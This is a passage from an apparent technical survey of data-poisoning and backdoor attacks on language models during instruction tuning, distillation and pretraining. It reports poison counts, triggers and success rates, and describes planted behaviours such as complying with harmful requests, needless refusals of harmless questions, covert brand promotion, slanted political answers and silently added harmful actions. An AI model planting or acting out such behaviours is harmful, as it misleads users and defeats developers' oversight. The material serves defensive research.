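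The researchers measured the attack's success by how far the model's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, dropped when they inserted the trigger into ordinary test inputs. Even an unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points, partly because the reference answers no longer matched the altered inputs. They then kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied only the number of tasks that contained them.

| Tasks poisoned | Poisoned examples per task | Drop in score |
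|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 378 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 42 | 8.0 to 43.5, depending on the run |
| 36 | 21 | 42.9 to 46.0, depending on the run |

Putting 756 poisoned examples in just two tasks barely worked. In another comparison, five examples in each poisoned task were nearly enough, with an average drop of 38.8 points. Across 36 tasks, that would be only 180 examples. The total number of examples can therefore be badly misleading if we don't know how they are spread across tasks, even for a single model and trigger.

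A likely explanation is that the model can learn a narrow rule when only a few tasks contain poisoned examples. The training data fit "when this phrase appears in this task, give a bad answer" just as well as "when this phrase appears, give a bad answer", but only the broader rule carries over to a new task.

The film-title classifier can illustrate how an attack works in the tasks where it was planted but fails in others. Suppose that each poisoned example raises two weights equally, one for the title in any task and one for the title in that particular task. If the poison is split evenly between two tasks, every example raises the general weight, but only half of them raise each task's own weight. Suppose training stops when the general weight and one task's own weight add up to 2.22. The general weight is then about 1.48, which is too small to flip the prediction for a text in a new task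 if the text's other words sum to −2. With 36 tasks, each task's own weight hardly rises, the general weight reaches about 2.16, and the prediction flips. Real models are not this simple, and the experiment did not isolate the cause.

A contributor who wants to damage a task he cannot edit may need access to several other tasks. Someone who can add five examples to each of several dozen projects may be a greater threat to that task than someone who can add hundreds to one project, though the second person could still plant a backdoor in that project's own task.

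### A trigger in place of the instruction

In the 2023 experiment, the trigger could be anywhere in an input. Xu, Ma and colleagues (*Instructions as Backdoors*, 2023) put the trigger in the task instruction and left the text and the correct response unchanged, which makes the attack clean-label. They poisoned 1% of each of four classification datasets (32 to 77 examples per dataset) and trained for three epochs. The results below are for FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google had already trained on instructions. Each figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of texts from other classes that the model put in the attacker's chosen class.

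| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotions in tweets | Question types | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in the text | 5.1% | 35.9% | 9.0% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| Rare word in the instruction | 6.7% | 40.4% | 8.7% | 35.6% | 22.8% |
| Unusual sentence structure in the text | 29.7% | 64.8% | 30.2% | 58.7% | 45.9% |
| Unrelated sentence in place of the instruction | 96.2% | 97.9% | 27.6% | 100% | 80.4% |
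| New, plausible instruction | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.5% | 99.1% | 95.4% |

The number of poisoned examples is the same within each column, but the success rate on film reviews ranges from 5% to 99%. Accuracy on clean film reviews was 95.6% before the attack and stayed between 95% and 96% in all these versions.

Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models are influenced more by instructions than by the text they apply to. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a rare word did only slightly better in the instruction than in the text. The length of the trigger may also matter. A complete new sentence contains many words and combinations of words that occur together only in poisoned examples. In the linear classifier, each would have its own weight, and all the weights would change at once. In a further experiment, models trained on instructions that the researchers had turned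 into long coded strings still responded to a string with 90% of it cut off, which is consistent with the learning being spread along the whole trigger.

The researchers also tested the claim that clean data leave a backdoor intact. They trained each poisoned model further on one of the other datasets, without poison. The model with a backdoor from the film reviews started with an ASR of 99.3%, which fell to 98.5% after training on question types, 97.8% after training on tweets, or 78.9% after training on hate speech. The linear classifier predicts no loss. The losses were far too small to remove the backdoor, but they suggest that clean examples do weaken it, slightly and unevenly.

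Xu and colleagues also tested the poisoned models on fifteen datasets from other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and reported that the backdoors had high success rates there too. They poisoned only one dataset at a time, so this result seems to conflict with the earlier attack, which failed when its 756 examples were concentrated in two tasks, but the two attacks planted different behaviour. Xu and colleagues planted a fixed class label, which a model can easily apply to another classification task, while the earlier attack had to ruin translations and summaries as well.

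### Forty examples and one short trigger

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used even fewer exposures. They poisoned 40 of 4,000 training examples, again 1%, and trained for two epochs, for a total of 80 exposures. They added a word or two to the end of each poisoned text and described the attack as clean-label. They chose the words with a search that used a model's gradients. An ordinary contractor could not run that search on a developer's private model, but words chosen on one Llama 2 model also worked on a larger one.

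The researchers compared their trigger with a fixed rare string, using the same number of poisoned examples for each. The table shows the models' accuracy on negative film reviews, where low accuracy means the attack succeeded.

| Model | Trained on clean data | Selected trigger | Rare string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 96.5% | 16.1% | 3.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 96.1% | 2.9% | 17.3% |
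| FLAN-T5, 3 billion weights | 94.5% | 8.0% | 97.6% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion weights | 96.1% | 7.5% | 96.1% |

Qiang and colleagues present their method as more effective than the rare string, and on FLAN-T5 it clearly was. On the smaller Llama 2 model, however, the rare string did more damage without any search. The rare string had no visible effect on either FLAN-T5 model, and Xu and colleagues had also found rare words weak there. Whether forty examples were enough therefore depended on how well the trigger suited the model. A developer who tests one model with one standard trigger and sees no effect has learned little about other triggers.

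The attack also worked when models had to identify which of eighteen subject areas a request to a voice assistant belonged to. When the trigger was present, accuracy fell from above 90% to between 16% and 31%, depending on the model. Without it, all the poisoned models performed almost as well as clean ones.

### Newer models

Models from 2024 and later are still vulnerable to triggers in their training data. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a one-word trigger that makes a model agree to requests it would normally refuse. On Llama models from 2024, the rate of agreement approached 100% once the training set contained about 50 poisoned examples. This threshold hardly changed between training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, even though the share of poisoned examples fell from 5% to 0.5%. The linear classifier predicts the same pattern, and Souly and colleagues also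 found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share during fine-tuning.

A planted behaviour can also depend on what the user writes, rather than being a fixed label or a single word of agreement. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small open model that answers questions about capital cities. Users sometimes suggest a wrong answer, and the model normally corrects them. When a short phrase precedes the question, the backdoored model adopts the user's suggestion instead. The attack success rate is close to 100%, while accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%. This behaviour would be harder to find by reading outputs than a fixed reply, because the wrong answer comes from the user and is different each time.

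Attackers can also plant several trigger phrases in one model. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) examined this with dirty-label examples making up 3% of the instruction data. In a set of 4,000 examples, that would be 120 poisoned ones, three times as many as Qiang and colleagues used for a single trigger.

Some behaviours take more examples to teach. The backdoor in *SilentCall* makes a model add a harmful action to the one the user asked for. Its 750-example minimum held across 161 training runs, even where the poison made up 49% of the data. In the linear classifier, the attacker only has to raise one number past a threshold. A model that learns to write a complete extra command, at the right moment and without mentioning it, has to get many tokens right, so it plausibly needs more examples. The result still agrees with the gradient argument in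 one respect, since a high share of poisoned data did not make up for a low count.

Even for one behaviour and one trigger, the number of poisoned examples does not determine the attack success rate. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept that number, the model, the clean data, the trigger and the planted behaviour the same, and changed only which examples were poisoned. Across three such settings on Llama 3, a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

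Poisoned examples interact. Two of them may be redundant, so that the second adds little to the first, or complementary, so that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The film-title classifier shows redundancy, since three identical examples add 0.88, 0.75 and then 0.59 to the weight. It doesn't show complementary effects, because every poisoned example pushes the same weight.

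Most published experiments choose their poisoned examples at random. According to Muhamed and colleagues, this can severely underestimate the worst case. Their search for strong sets of examples raised the attack success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best methods that score examples one at a time. The search needed a few hundred trial runs of training and testing, but the results of small-scale runs held at full scale. An attacker who can practise on a similar open model may therefore need fewer examples than the random-choice experiments suggest, while one who chooses carelessly may achieve almost nothing with the same number.

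## Attacks that need no special phrase

In the film example, the title *The Copper Lighthouse* was the trigger. Suppose the contributor instead wants the model to recommend the film whenever someone asks what to watch. The title is now part of the planted behaviour, which the model produces in response to a request that thousands of people make in their own words. In trigger-free poisoning like this, searching prompts or training instructions for an odd string finds nothing, because there isn't one. The attacker also doesn't need to get a phrase into anybody's prompt, since ordinary users set off the behaviour.

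A model can learn this kind of condition because it already responds differently to different topics and tasks. The gradients of the poisoned examples reinforce whatever the examples share, whether a phrase or a subject. Attacking a subject is harder in one way, because clean data rarely mention an invented film but may well contain many honest answers to people looking for something to watch. Training on those answers works against the poison.

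### A brand name in ordinary answers

In 2023 *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* introduced AutoPoison, an early attack of this kind that has no trigger condition. It uses a second language model to write the poisoned responses. The attacker gives this model an ordinary instruction and asks it to include a brand name in its answer. The training pair combines the answer with the original instruction and omits the request, so it looks like a normal question with a fluent reply that happens to name a company. In another version, the attacker asks the model to explain why it cannot answer, which produces plausible refusals of harmless questions.

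The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples, or 520 to 5,200. They trained OPT models, a family of open models from 2022, on the set for three epochs and tested them on a different kind of data, the collection Databricks employees wrote for Dolly. The more poison the training set contained, the more often the models named the brand, McDonald's. When a tester asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model put McDonald's first. Models trained on the refusals declined to name the largest US state or to help with a broken air conditioner.

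Well-written poisoned responses had more effect than crude ones made by inserting the brand at a random point in existing responses. The helper's refusals also looked ordinary when measured by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. Their perplexity averaged 3.68, compared with 3.90 for the clean responses.

AutoPoison used a lot of poisoned data by later standards, and its effects were easy to notice. It drew its instructions at random from the training set, so the brand could appear in an answer on any topic, and a user who asked a few unrelated questions might become suspicious. Llama 2, the newest model in the study, named the brand less often than two older models of similar size when 5% or less of the training data was poisoned. Later experiments with far less poisoned data give little support to reading this as an early sign that newer models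 would resist such attacks.

### A hidden instruction on one topic

Restricting the behaviour to one topic makes it harder to notice, and it can also make the attack stronger. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to behave as if someone had added a hidden instruction to every question on a chosen topic. Despite its name, virtual prompt injection is a form of poisoning, since nobody adds anything to the prompt when the model is in use. If x is the user's question, p the hidden instruction and T the set of questions on the topic, the poisoned model M gives:

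M(x) = the response to x and p together, if x is in T

M(x) = the response to x alone, otherwise

The hidden instruction doesn't appear in the training data either. The poisoned examples pair questions on the topic with the responses the instruction would have produced, and the model learns the rule that connects them.

In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model from early 2023 on 52,000 machine-written examples. They poisoned 520 of these to make the model subtly negative about a topic. The table shows the percentage of answers about each topic that were negative. The last column gives the same percentage for text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned responses, when the prompt explicitly told it to be negative.

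| Topic | No poison | AutoPoison, random subjects | Poison on this topic only | Stronger model, openly told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

With the same number of examples, poison concentrated on the topic had more effect than AutoPoison's in all three cases. Its effect was within five percentage points of what the stronger model did when asked. Yan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI was the easiest subject to slant because it was still fairly new, whereas the pretraining data contained decades of argument about abortion.

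The attack on Biden needed far fewer examples. With 52 examples, or 0.1% of the data, 40% of the answers were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. Over three epochs, 26 examples amount to only 78 exposures. Increasing the number from 52 to 520 added less than five percentage points, probably because some questions can't be given a slanted answer. For example, a question about which president Biden served under has a one-word answer. The attack success rate (ASR) may therefore understate how slanted the answers to open questions became.

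A different behaviour on the same model took roughly ten times as many examples. The aim was to make the model add a harmless line, which prints a fixed message, to any Python program it wrote. The line began to appear at about 260 poisoned examples, and with 520 it was in 39.6% of the programs. Yan and colleagues suggest that the behaviour was hard to learn because the line had nothing to do with the request and could go almost anywhere in the code. The model learned fairly precisely to add the line only to Python, since just 3.0% of its answers to Java questions contained it.

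A defender could have noticed that the slant lowered the quality of the model's answers, but only by checking its answers about Biden. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the model's general answers 5.1 without the poison and 5.0 with it, while its rating of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3. Human readers might do worse than GPT-4, since Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to identify when they read the responses without consulting outside sources.

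They also tried the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned model's answers about Biden were negative 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Ten examples for one kind of task

In May 2026 *PoisonForge* reported tests of newer models with less poison. The poisoned examples were meant to teach a model to mention something the attacker had chosen when given a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each training set held 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 benign ones, 50 from each of 20 tasks. Six epochs of training gave 60 exposures to poisoned examples. The researchers tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters (weights), including two from the Qwen 3 family, released in 2025.

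They also varied the content of the ten examples. The attacker's item was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. It was either one fixed item or any item of that kind, and it appeared once or five times in each poisoned response. Across the 16 resulting configurations and all 12 models, the mean ASR on the poem task was 38.8%.

| Mentions in each poisoned response | One fixed item | Any item of the kind |
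|---|---|---|
| One | 26.0% | 21.1% |
| Five | 57.7% | 50.4% |

The ASR was above 70% on 11 of the 12 models, but this more alarming result counts only each model's most vulnerable configuration out of the 16. The highest was 91.5%, for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and the exception was Mistral 7B, at 57.1%. An attacker who picked a configuration at random would on average do much worse, though some of the patterns held for every model.

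Mentioning the attacker's item five times in each poisoned example gave a higher ASR than mentioning it once, for every model and every kind of item. On average, the ASR roughly doubled. Each mention adds a training token that favours the item, so ten examples with five mentions each have a stronger effect than ten with one.

The kind of item mattered too. With five mentions, models inserted the chosen year in 64.5% of poems when the poisoned examples all used that year, and inserted some year in 77.9% when the examples used several. Those ten varied examples contained only seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average, most of which were not in the poisoned data. They had apparently learned a general rule that a poem should mention a year. A defender who looked for one repeated string in the outputs would miss this attack.

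Names of people showed the opposite pattern. The ASR was 50.4% when the poisoned examples used one fixed name but only 12.7% when they used several, and the models mostly repeated the two or three names from the poison. *PoisonForge* attributes this to years forming a small, regular set, unlike people's names. The figures for animals are harder to interpret, because a poem may well mention birds without any poisoning.

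It is still unclear whether familiar or unfamiliar content is easier to plant. In the AutoPoison experiments, an invented brand had the largest effect. In *PoisonForge*, fixed words that are common on the web were easier to plant than rarer ones, but *PoisonForge* tested only four words, each naming a different kind of thing, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of how common a word is from the effect of what it names.

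Longer responses were harder to poison. With a fixed item and one mention, the mean ASR fell from 33.7% for responses of 100 words to 26.0% at 500 words and 11.4% at 1,000. *PoisonForge* attributes this to dilution, since one mention is a smaller part of a longer text. In a follow-up with one model and 1,000-word responses, the ASR for a fixed year rose from 13.2% to 45.6% when the year always came near the start of the poisoned responses, and to 32.2% when it always came near the end. A consistent position may therefore matter as well as the amount of surrounding text.

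The task made a large difference. The mean ASR was 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. A title of about three words leaves the model free to write almost anything, while a list of facts leaves much less room for the attacker's item. Model size had no significant effect. Larger OPT models were more vulnerable in the AutoPoison experiments, but that pattern does not seem to be general.

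The behaviour stayed almost entirely within the poisoned task. On other tasks, the attacker's item appeared in 0.47% of responses on average, and in no more than 6.6% for any model and configuration. Compared with the models before any fine-tuning, scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, and nearly half of the changes were improvements. The changes are so small that the choice of baseline hardly matters.

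The training method may make the attack look easier than it would be elsewhere. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. On three of the models, LoRA gave a mean attack success rate of 43.1%, while training all the weights gave 4.7%. *PoisonForge* suggests that full training spreads the poison's signal over too many weights. Full training also used a learning rate ten times lower, which could explain part of the gap.

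The other is the lack of competing clean data. None of the 1,000 benign examples belonged to the attacked task, so the poison was about 1% of the training set but 100% of the examples for that task. A developer whose data already include several hundred clean poems would probably be harder to attack, but the benchmark does not measure how much harder.

### Reasoning on one subject, behaviour on another

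Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers can teach this with public collections of questions, traces and answers. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered some of the traces in such a collection but kept the questions and the correct final answers, so a developer who checked only the answers would find nothing wrong.

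In most of the experiments, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from 2024 on 1,000 examples for three epochs. In one, they altered the traces of ten organic chemistry problems to promote an invented textbook. When they asked the model to recommend study materials for organic chemistry, it named the book 79.0% of the time. It never did so in answers on other subjects. Doubling the number of poisoned examples to 20, or 2% of the set, raised the ASR only slightly, to above 80%.

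The behaviour could also be unrelated to the questions. After training on ten altered chemistry traces, the model recommended a particular company's VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic, in 69.0% of its answers about online privacy. In a third experiment, 200 altered examples among 20,000 programming problems led the model to use the wrong software library in 98% of the web-scraping programs it wrote, although none of the altered problems involved web scraping.

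*Thought-Transfer* describes these as effects on tasks absent from the training data. That is true of the questions but less so of the traces, because the researchers made the poison by merging reasoning about privacy that favoured the VPN into the reasoning about chemistry. A reviewer who sorts examples by question would not look for text about privacy there.

False beliefs were harder to plant than recommendations. The researchers tried to teach the model that only molecules resembling benzene are aromatic, a basic chemistry error, and succeeded in 43.0% of answers. They again used chemistry problems to try to make it exaggerate how much anonymity a VPN provides, and succeeded in 22.0%. They think the rates were lower because correct information in the pretraining data competed with the false claims, which doesn't happen with an invented textbook.

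Further clean training had almost no effect on the textbook recommendation. The researchers trained a poisoned model for three more epochs on an equal amount of clean reasoning data, and the ASR fell from 81.0% to 80.0%, a difference of one answer in 100 test questions. Preference training had a larger effect. On a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, two epochs on 10,000 pairs of better and worse mathematical solutions reduced the ASR from 60.0% to 51.0%. But the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%, so the training may have damaged what the model had learned in general. Neither dataset was designed to correct book recommendations, and preference data on that subject might work better.

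The poisoned 14-billion-parameter model also scored at least ten percentage points higher than the original on most of the reasoning benchmarks. The gain was about the same at different shares of poisoned data, so it came from the reasoning data as a whole. A developer who judges a dataset by training on it and checking the scores would think the poisoned one was good.

### From a teacher model to its student

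Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model, the student, on answers from a larger one, the teacher. Poison in the teacher's training data can reach the student this way, even if the student's developer never handles that data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemma 2 models from 2024. They put 25 poisoned examples into a teacher's training set of 10,000 and trained for ten epochs, for a total of 250 exposures to poisoned examples. In the poisoned examples, summaries of product reviews ended with a suggestion to try an invented shop.

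The teacher, with 9 billion parameters, advertised the shop in 69.4% of its review summaries, and the student, with 2 billion, did so in 76.9%. Neither mentioned the shop on other tasks. The difference in rates is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so on its own it would not show that distillation strengthens the bias. However, the student's rate was also higher than the teacher's in three other pairings of models and for all five other behaviours the researchers tried.

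A likely reason is that the teacher produced many more poisoned examples than the attacker supplied. The student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, 500 for each of ten tasks. If 69.4% of the answers on the poisoned task contained the advertisement, the attacker's 25 examples led to about 347 in the student's training set, or 7% of the total. Checking how much the attacker contributed is therefore a poor way to estimate how much poison the student receives.

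In a broader version of the attack, Chaudhari and colleagues spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the shop in 5.6% of answers and the student in 33.4%. By the same arithmetic, well over 3,000 of the student's 5,000 training examples would have contained the advertisement, spread across all ten of its tasks. Wan and colleagues had found that a planted behaviour carries over to new tasks more easily when the poisoned examples cover many tasks, and the student's data fit that description far better than the teacher's.

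Chaudhari and colleagues trained all the weights for some of their other behaviours, and the attack still worked well, whereas *PoisonForge* found low success rates with full training. For example, a poisoned teacher inserted a suspicious link in 82.8% of its review summaries, and its student did so in 92.2%. Full training is therefore not a dependable defence, although these runs had more poisoned examples, in a larger dataset, than *PoisonForge*'s.

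### A request for a short answer

The condition can also be the form of answer that a user asks for. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes BrieFool, an attack in which the planted behaviour appears when the user asks for a short reply. Users can phrase this request in many ways, such as giving a word limit or asking the model to be brief, and the poisoned examples cover a range of them so that the model responds to the meaning rather than to one wording. The condition therefore lies somewhere between a trigger phrase and a topic, because it is in the prompt but no single string identifies it.

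He and colleagues used it to make a model comply with dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse, and also to make the model reason or write badly. They report success rates of up to 94.3% on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model first released in 2023. In an earlier version of the work, *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (2024), 20 poisoned examples were enough for a 100% success rate on the same model when the prompt limited the length of the answer. Tan and colleagues later made newer models comply with unsafe requests too, but their attack used a trigger word.

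Users ask for brevity so often that ordinary use would soon trigger a behaviour tied to such requests. This makes the attack more practical, because the attacker can rely on users to activate it. But it also gives a developer a good chance of seeing the bad answers in routine tests, if those tests include requests for short replies.

### Harms demonstrated so far

The best-supported harms are slanted opinions, product promotion and needless refusals. Evidence for factual errors is weaker, as the lower success rates in *Thought-Transfer* suggest. There is also some evidence of damage to security. Besides the suspicious links, Chaudhari and colleagues planted a weakness in password-generating code. The weakness appeared in 75.8% of the teacher's programs and 88.5% of the student's.

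Most of these studies count an attack as successful if the planted content appears in the answer. For the invented shop, the main test was whether the answer named it. None of the experiments measured whether readers bought anything, followed a link or changed their minds, so a clumsy advertisement would count as much as a persuasive one.

Evidence on political influence is limited. Yan and colleagues slanted answers about a president, but on models from 2023. In 2025, Chaudhari and colleagues wanted to test propaganda, but their organisations' rules prevented it. They tested harmless substitutes instead, such as setting children's poems in the United States and suggesting a meat dish in recipe summaries. The student model did this in 89.0% of the poems and 72.4% of the recipe summaries. These results show that a model can learn a theme with no fixed wording, but results may differ for opinions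 on a contested subject, as the figures for abortion suggest.

None of these attacks made a model take a harmful action with software tools, such as sending a file or changing an account. *SilentCall* demonstrated that kind of behaviour, but its backdoors depended on a trigger.

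## Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Most of the experiments described so far cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, because each kept its training set at one size. Doubling the number of poisoned examples in a set of 52,000 also doubles their share, so either could explain a higher attack success rate (ASR). To separate the two effects, researchers need to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data.

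According to Souly and colleagues, earlier studies of backdoors planted after pretraining did not vary the mixture in this way and often reported only the share of poisoned examples. Studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, however large the model. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used in their attack.

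However, larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published experiments that kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing other conditions.

### A hundred times more clean data

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model that already refuses harmful requests. The training data mixed ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request ended with the trigger and the response complied. If the attack works, the model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is present and still refuses them otherwise. Each run lasted one epoch, so the model saw each poisoned example once. The researchers repeated each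 setting five times.

When the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack success rate hardly changed for a given number of poisoned examples. The backdoored models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples than Llama. Why it needed more is unknown, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models.

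A second test on GPT-3.5-turbo gives the clearest numbers. The clean data were English questions with English answers. In the poisoned examples, the trigger followed an English question and the answer was in German. This behaviour is easy to score because nobody has to judge how harmful an answer is. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the ASR always passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

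These data support little more than "near-constant", the term in the paper's title. The range from 50 to 90 is almost a factor of two, and cost limited most settings at the largest size to a single run, so a modest rise in the requirement could have gone unnoticed. A proportional rise would have been noticed, because if a 5% share were necessary, the largest set would have needed 5,000 poisoned examples.

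The design of the Llama experiment also limits the result. The number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so only the number of ordinary instructions grew from one training set to the next. Those instructions never contained the trigger, and in the film-title classifier such examples do not change the trigger's weight. The experiment therefore supports a claim about clean data unrelated to the trigger, but not about a corpus in which clean examples also contain the trigger phrase and contradict the planted behaviour.

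Tan and colleagues found a similar threshold for Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their result has the same limitation, because they also paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of refusals. With more than 50 poisoned examples, the models gave the planted word of agreement nearly every time, but went on to produce harmful content in at most about 80% of cases. GPT-3.5 mostly gave the word and stopped. The number of examples needed to install a response to a trigger may therefore be a poor predictor of how much harm follows from it.

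The result was the same in pretraining, on a much larger scale. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, each trained on the usual amount of data for its size. Since model size and data usually grow together, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the result held.

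### Reading the fitted curve

Souly and colleagues summarised the Llama results in a formula. With n for the size of the training set and β for the poison count in single examples, it is:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The term 0.86^β is 1 when there is no poison and shrinks by 14% with each poisoned example, to 0.049 at β = 20 and about 0.0005 at β = 50. The formula raises n to the negative of this term and multiplies the result by 0.86 to give the ASR. For 20 poisoned examples among 1,000, the power is 1,000^(−0.049), or 0.713, and the ASR is 61%. For 20 among 100,000, the power is 0.569 and the ASR is 49%. At β = 50, the exponent is so close to zero that the power is almost 1 for any realistic n, and the ASR is just under its ceiling of 86%.

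| Training examples (n) | ASR with 20 poisoned | ASR with 50 poisoned | Poisoned examples for an 80% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 86% | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 86% | about 32 |
| 100,000 | 49% | 85% | about 34 |

Extra clean data weaken the attack in this formula, but a few more poisoned examples make up for it. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies the logarithm of n by 5/3. To compensate, the attacker has to shrink 0.86^β to three fifths of its value, which takes 3.4 more poisoned examples whatever the target ASR. If the attack needed a fixed share of the data instead, the requirement would rise from 30 poisoned examples to 3,000.

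The researchers found the formula by symbolic regression, in which a program combines permitted operations, such as multiplication and exponentiation, to find a simple formula that fits the data. They warn that many other formulas behave similarly within the range they tested. Adding or removing some data points, or permitting different operations, could produce a different formula.

Two comparisons with the paper's own results justify caution about its formulas. The first formula cannot give an ASR above 86%, but one Llama model trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. For the language test on GPT-3.5-turbo, the paper gives a similar formula, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β). It predicts an ASR of 80% with 32 poisoned examples in the smallest training set and 37 in the largest, but reaching that rate in the actual runs took 50 to 90. Rounding may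 explain much of the gap, since replacing 0.9 with 0.94 raises the two predictions to 54 and 63. The formulas show that training-set size mattered little between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but they are a poor guide to how many poisoned examples a developer could tolerate. Nobody has checked them against the million-example sets that developers now use.

### Learning rate and batch size

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant only if the training settings do. OpenAI's service lets customers set a multiplier on the learning rate. In the language test with 1,000 examples, the ASR passed 80% at 20 poisoned examples when the multiplier was 16, and at 90 when it was 1. An increase is expected, because smaller training steps need more repetition to have the same effect, but a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate raised the number needed only 4.5 times. In sets of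 10,000 examples, Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

Changing the learning rate thus mattered more in these experiments than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data. This sensitivity also makes it hard to apply the headline figures to a real developer's training. The main Llama runs used a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the peak rate that OLMo 2's developers used for instruction tuning. At the OLMo 2 rate, 50 poisoned examples seen once might well be too few. Training for several epochs would make the attack easier, since each pass repeats the poisoned examples.

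Batch size has a less obvious effect. Poisoned examples in the same batch share a single training step. Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, an open model from 2023, with batches of 1,024 texts. Poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the texts in each poisoned batch. The model needed more poisoned texts in total to learn to switch language at the trigger when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them. The researchers suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and that concentrating the poison in fewer batches wastes some of it.

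On this account, the number of poisoned training steps, as in the film-title calculation, matters more than the number of poisoned examples. In instruction tuning the two numbers usually coincide. For example, if 50 poisoned examples are scattered among 100,000 and the batch size is 32, there are more than 3,000 batches, and two poisoned examples rarely land in the same one.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

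Under both simple rules, clean data never hurts the developer, but Clarke and colleagues found a case in which it makes the attack work.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. To make the poison, the researchers told a copy of the model, the teacher, to answer everything in German and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that were plain lists, so the training data contained no German. Earlier research had shown that such lists can pass a teacher's habits to a student built from the same original model, an effect called subliminal learning. Every poisoned prompt contained the same first name, which served as the trigger. The clean examples were lists that the ordinary model wrote for prompts with other names or none. After training the student for ten epochs, the researchers asked it everyday questions and counted the answers in German.

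| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Answers in German when the prompt contained the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 70.0% |
| 650 | 100,000 | 32.7% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 18.0% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0% |

The first and third rows contain the same 5,000 poisoned lists. The extra training steps that come with more clean data do not explain the difference between them, since training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still gave 0%. In the sets that contained clean lists, prompts with other names produced no German answers. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the model gave a few German answers, about as often for names absent from the training data as for the trigger. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and was zero when the data were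 all clean or all poisoned. A second set of runs also showed a rise and fall, but with a lower peak at a slightly different share, so the exact figures are uncertain.

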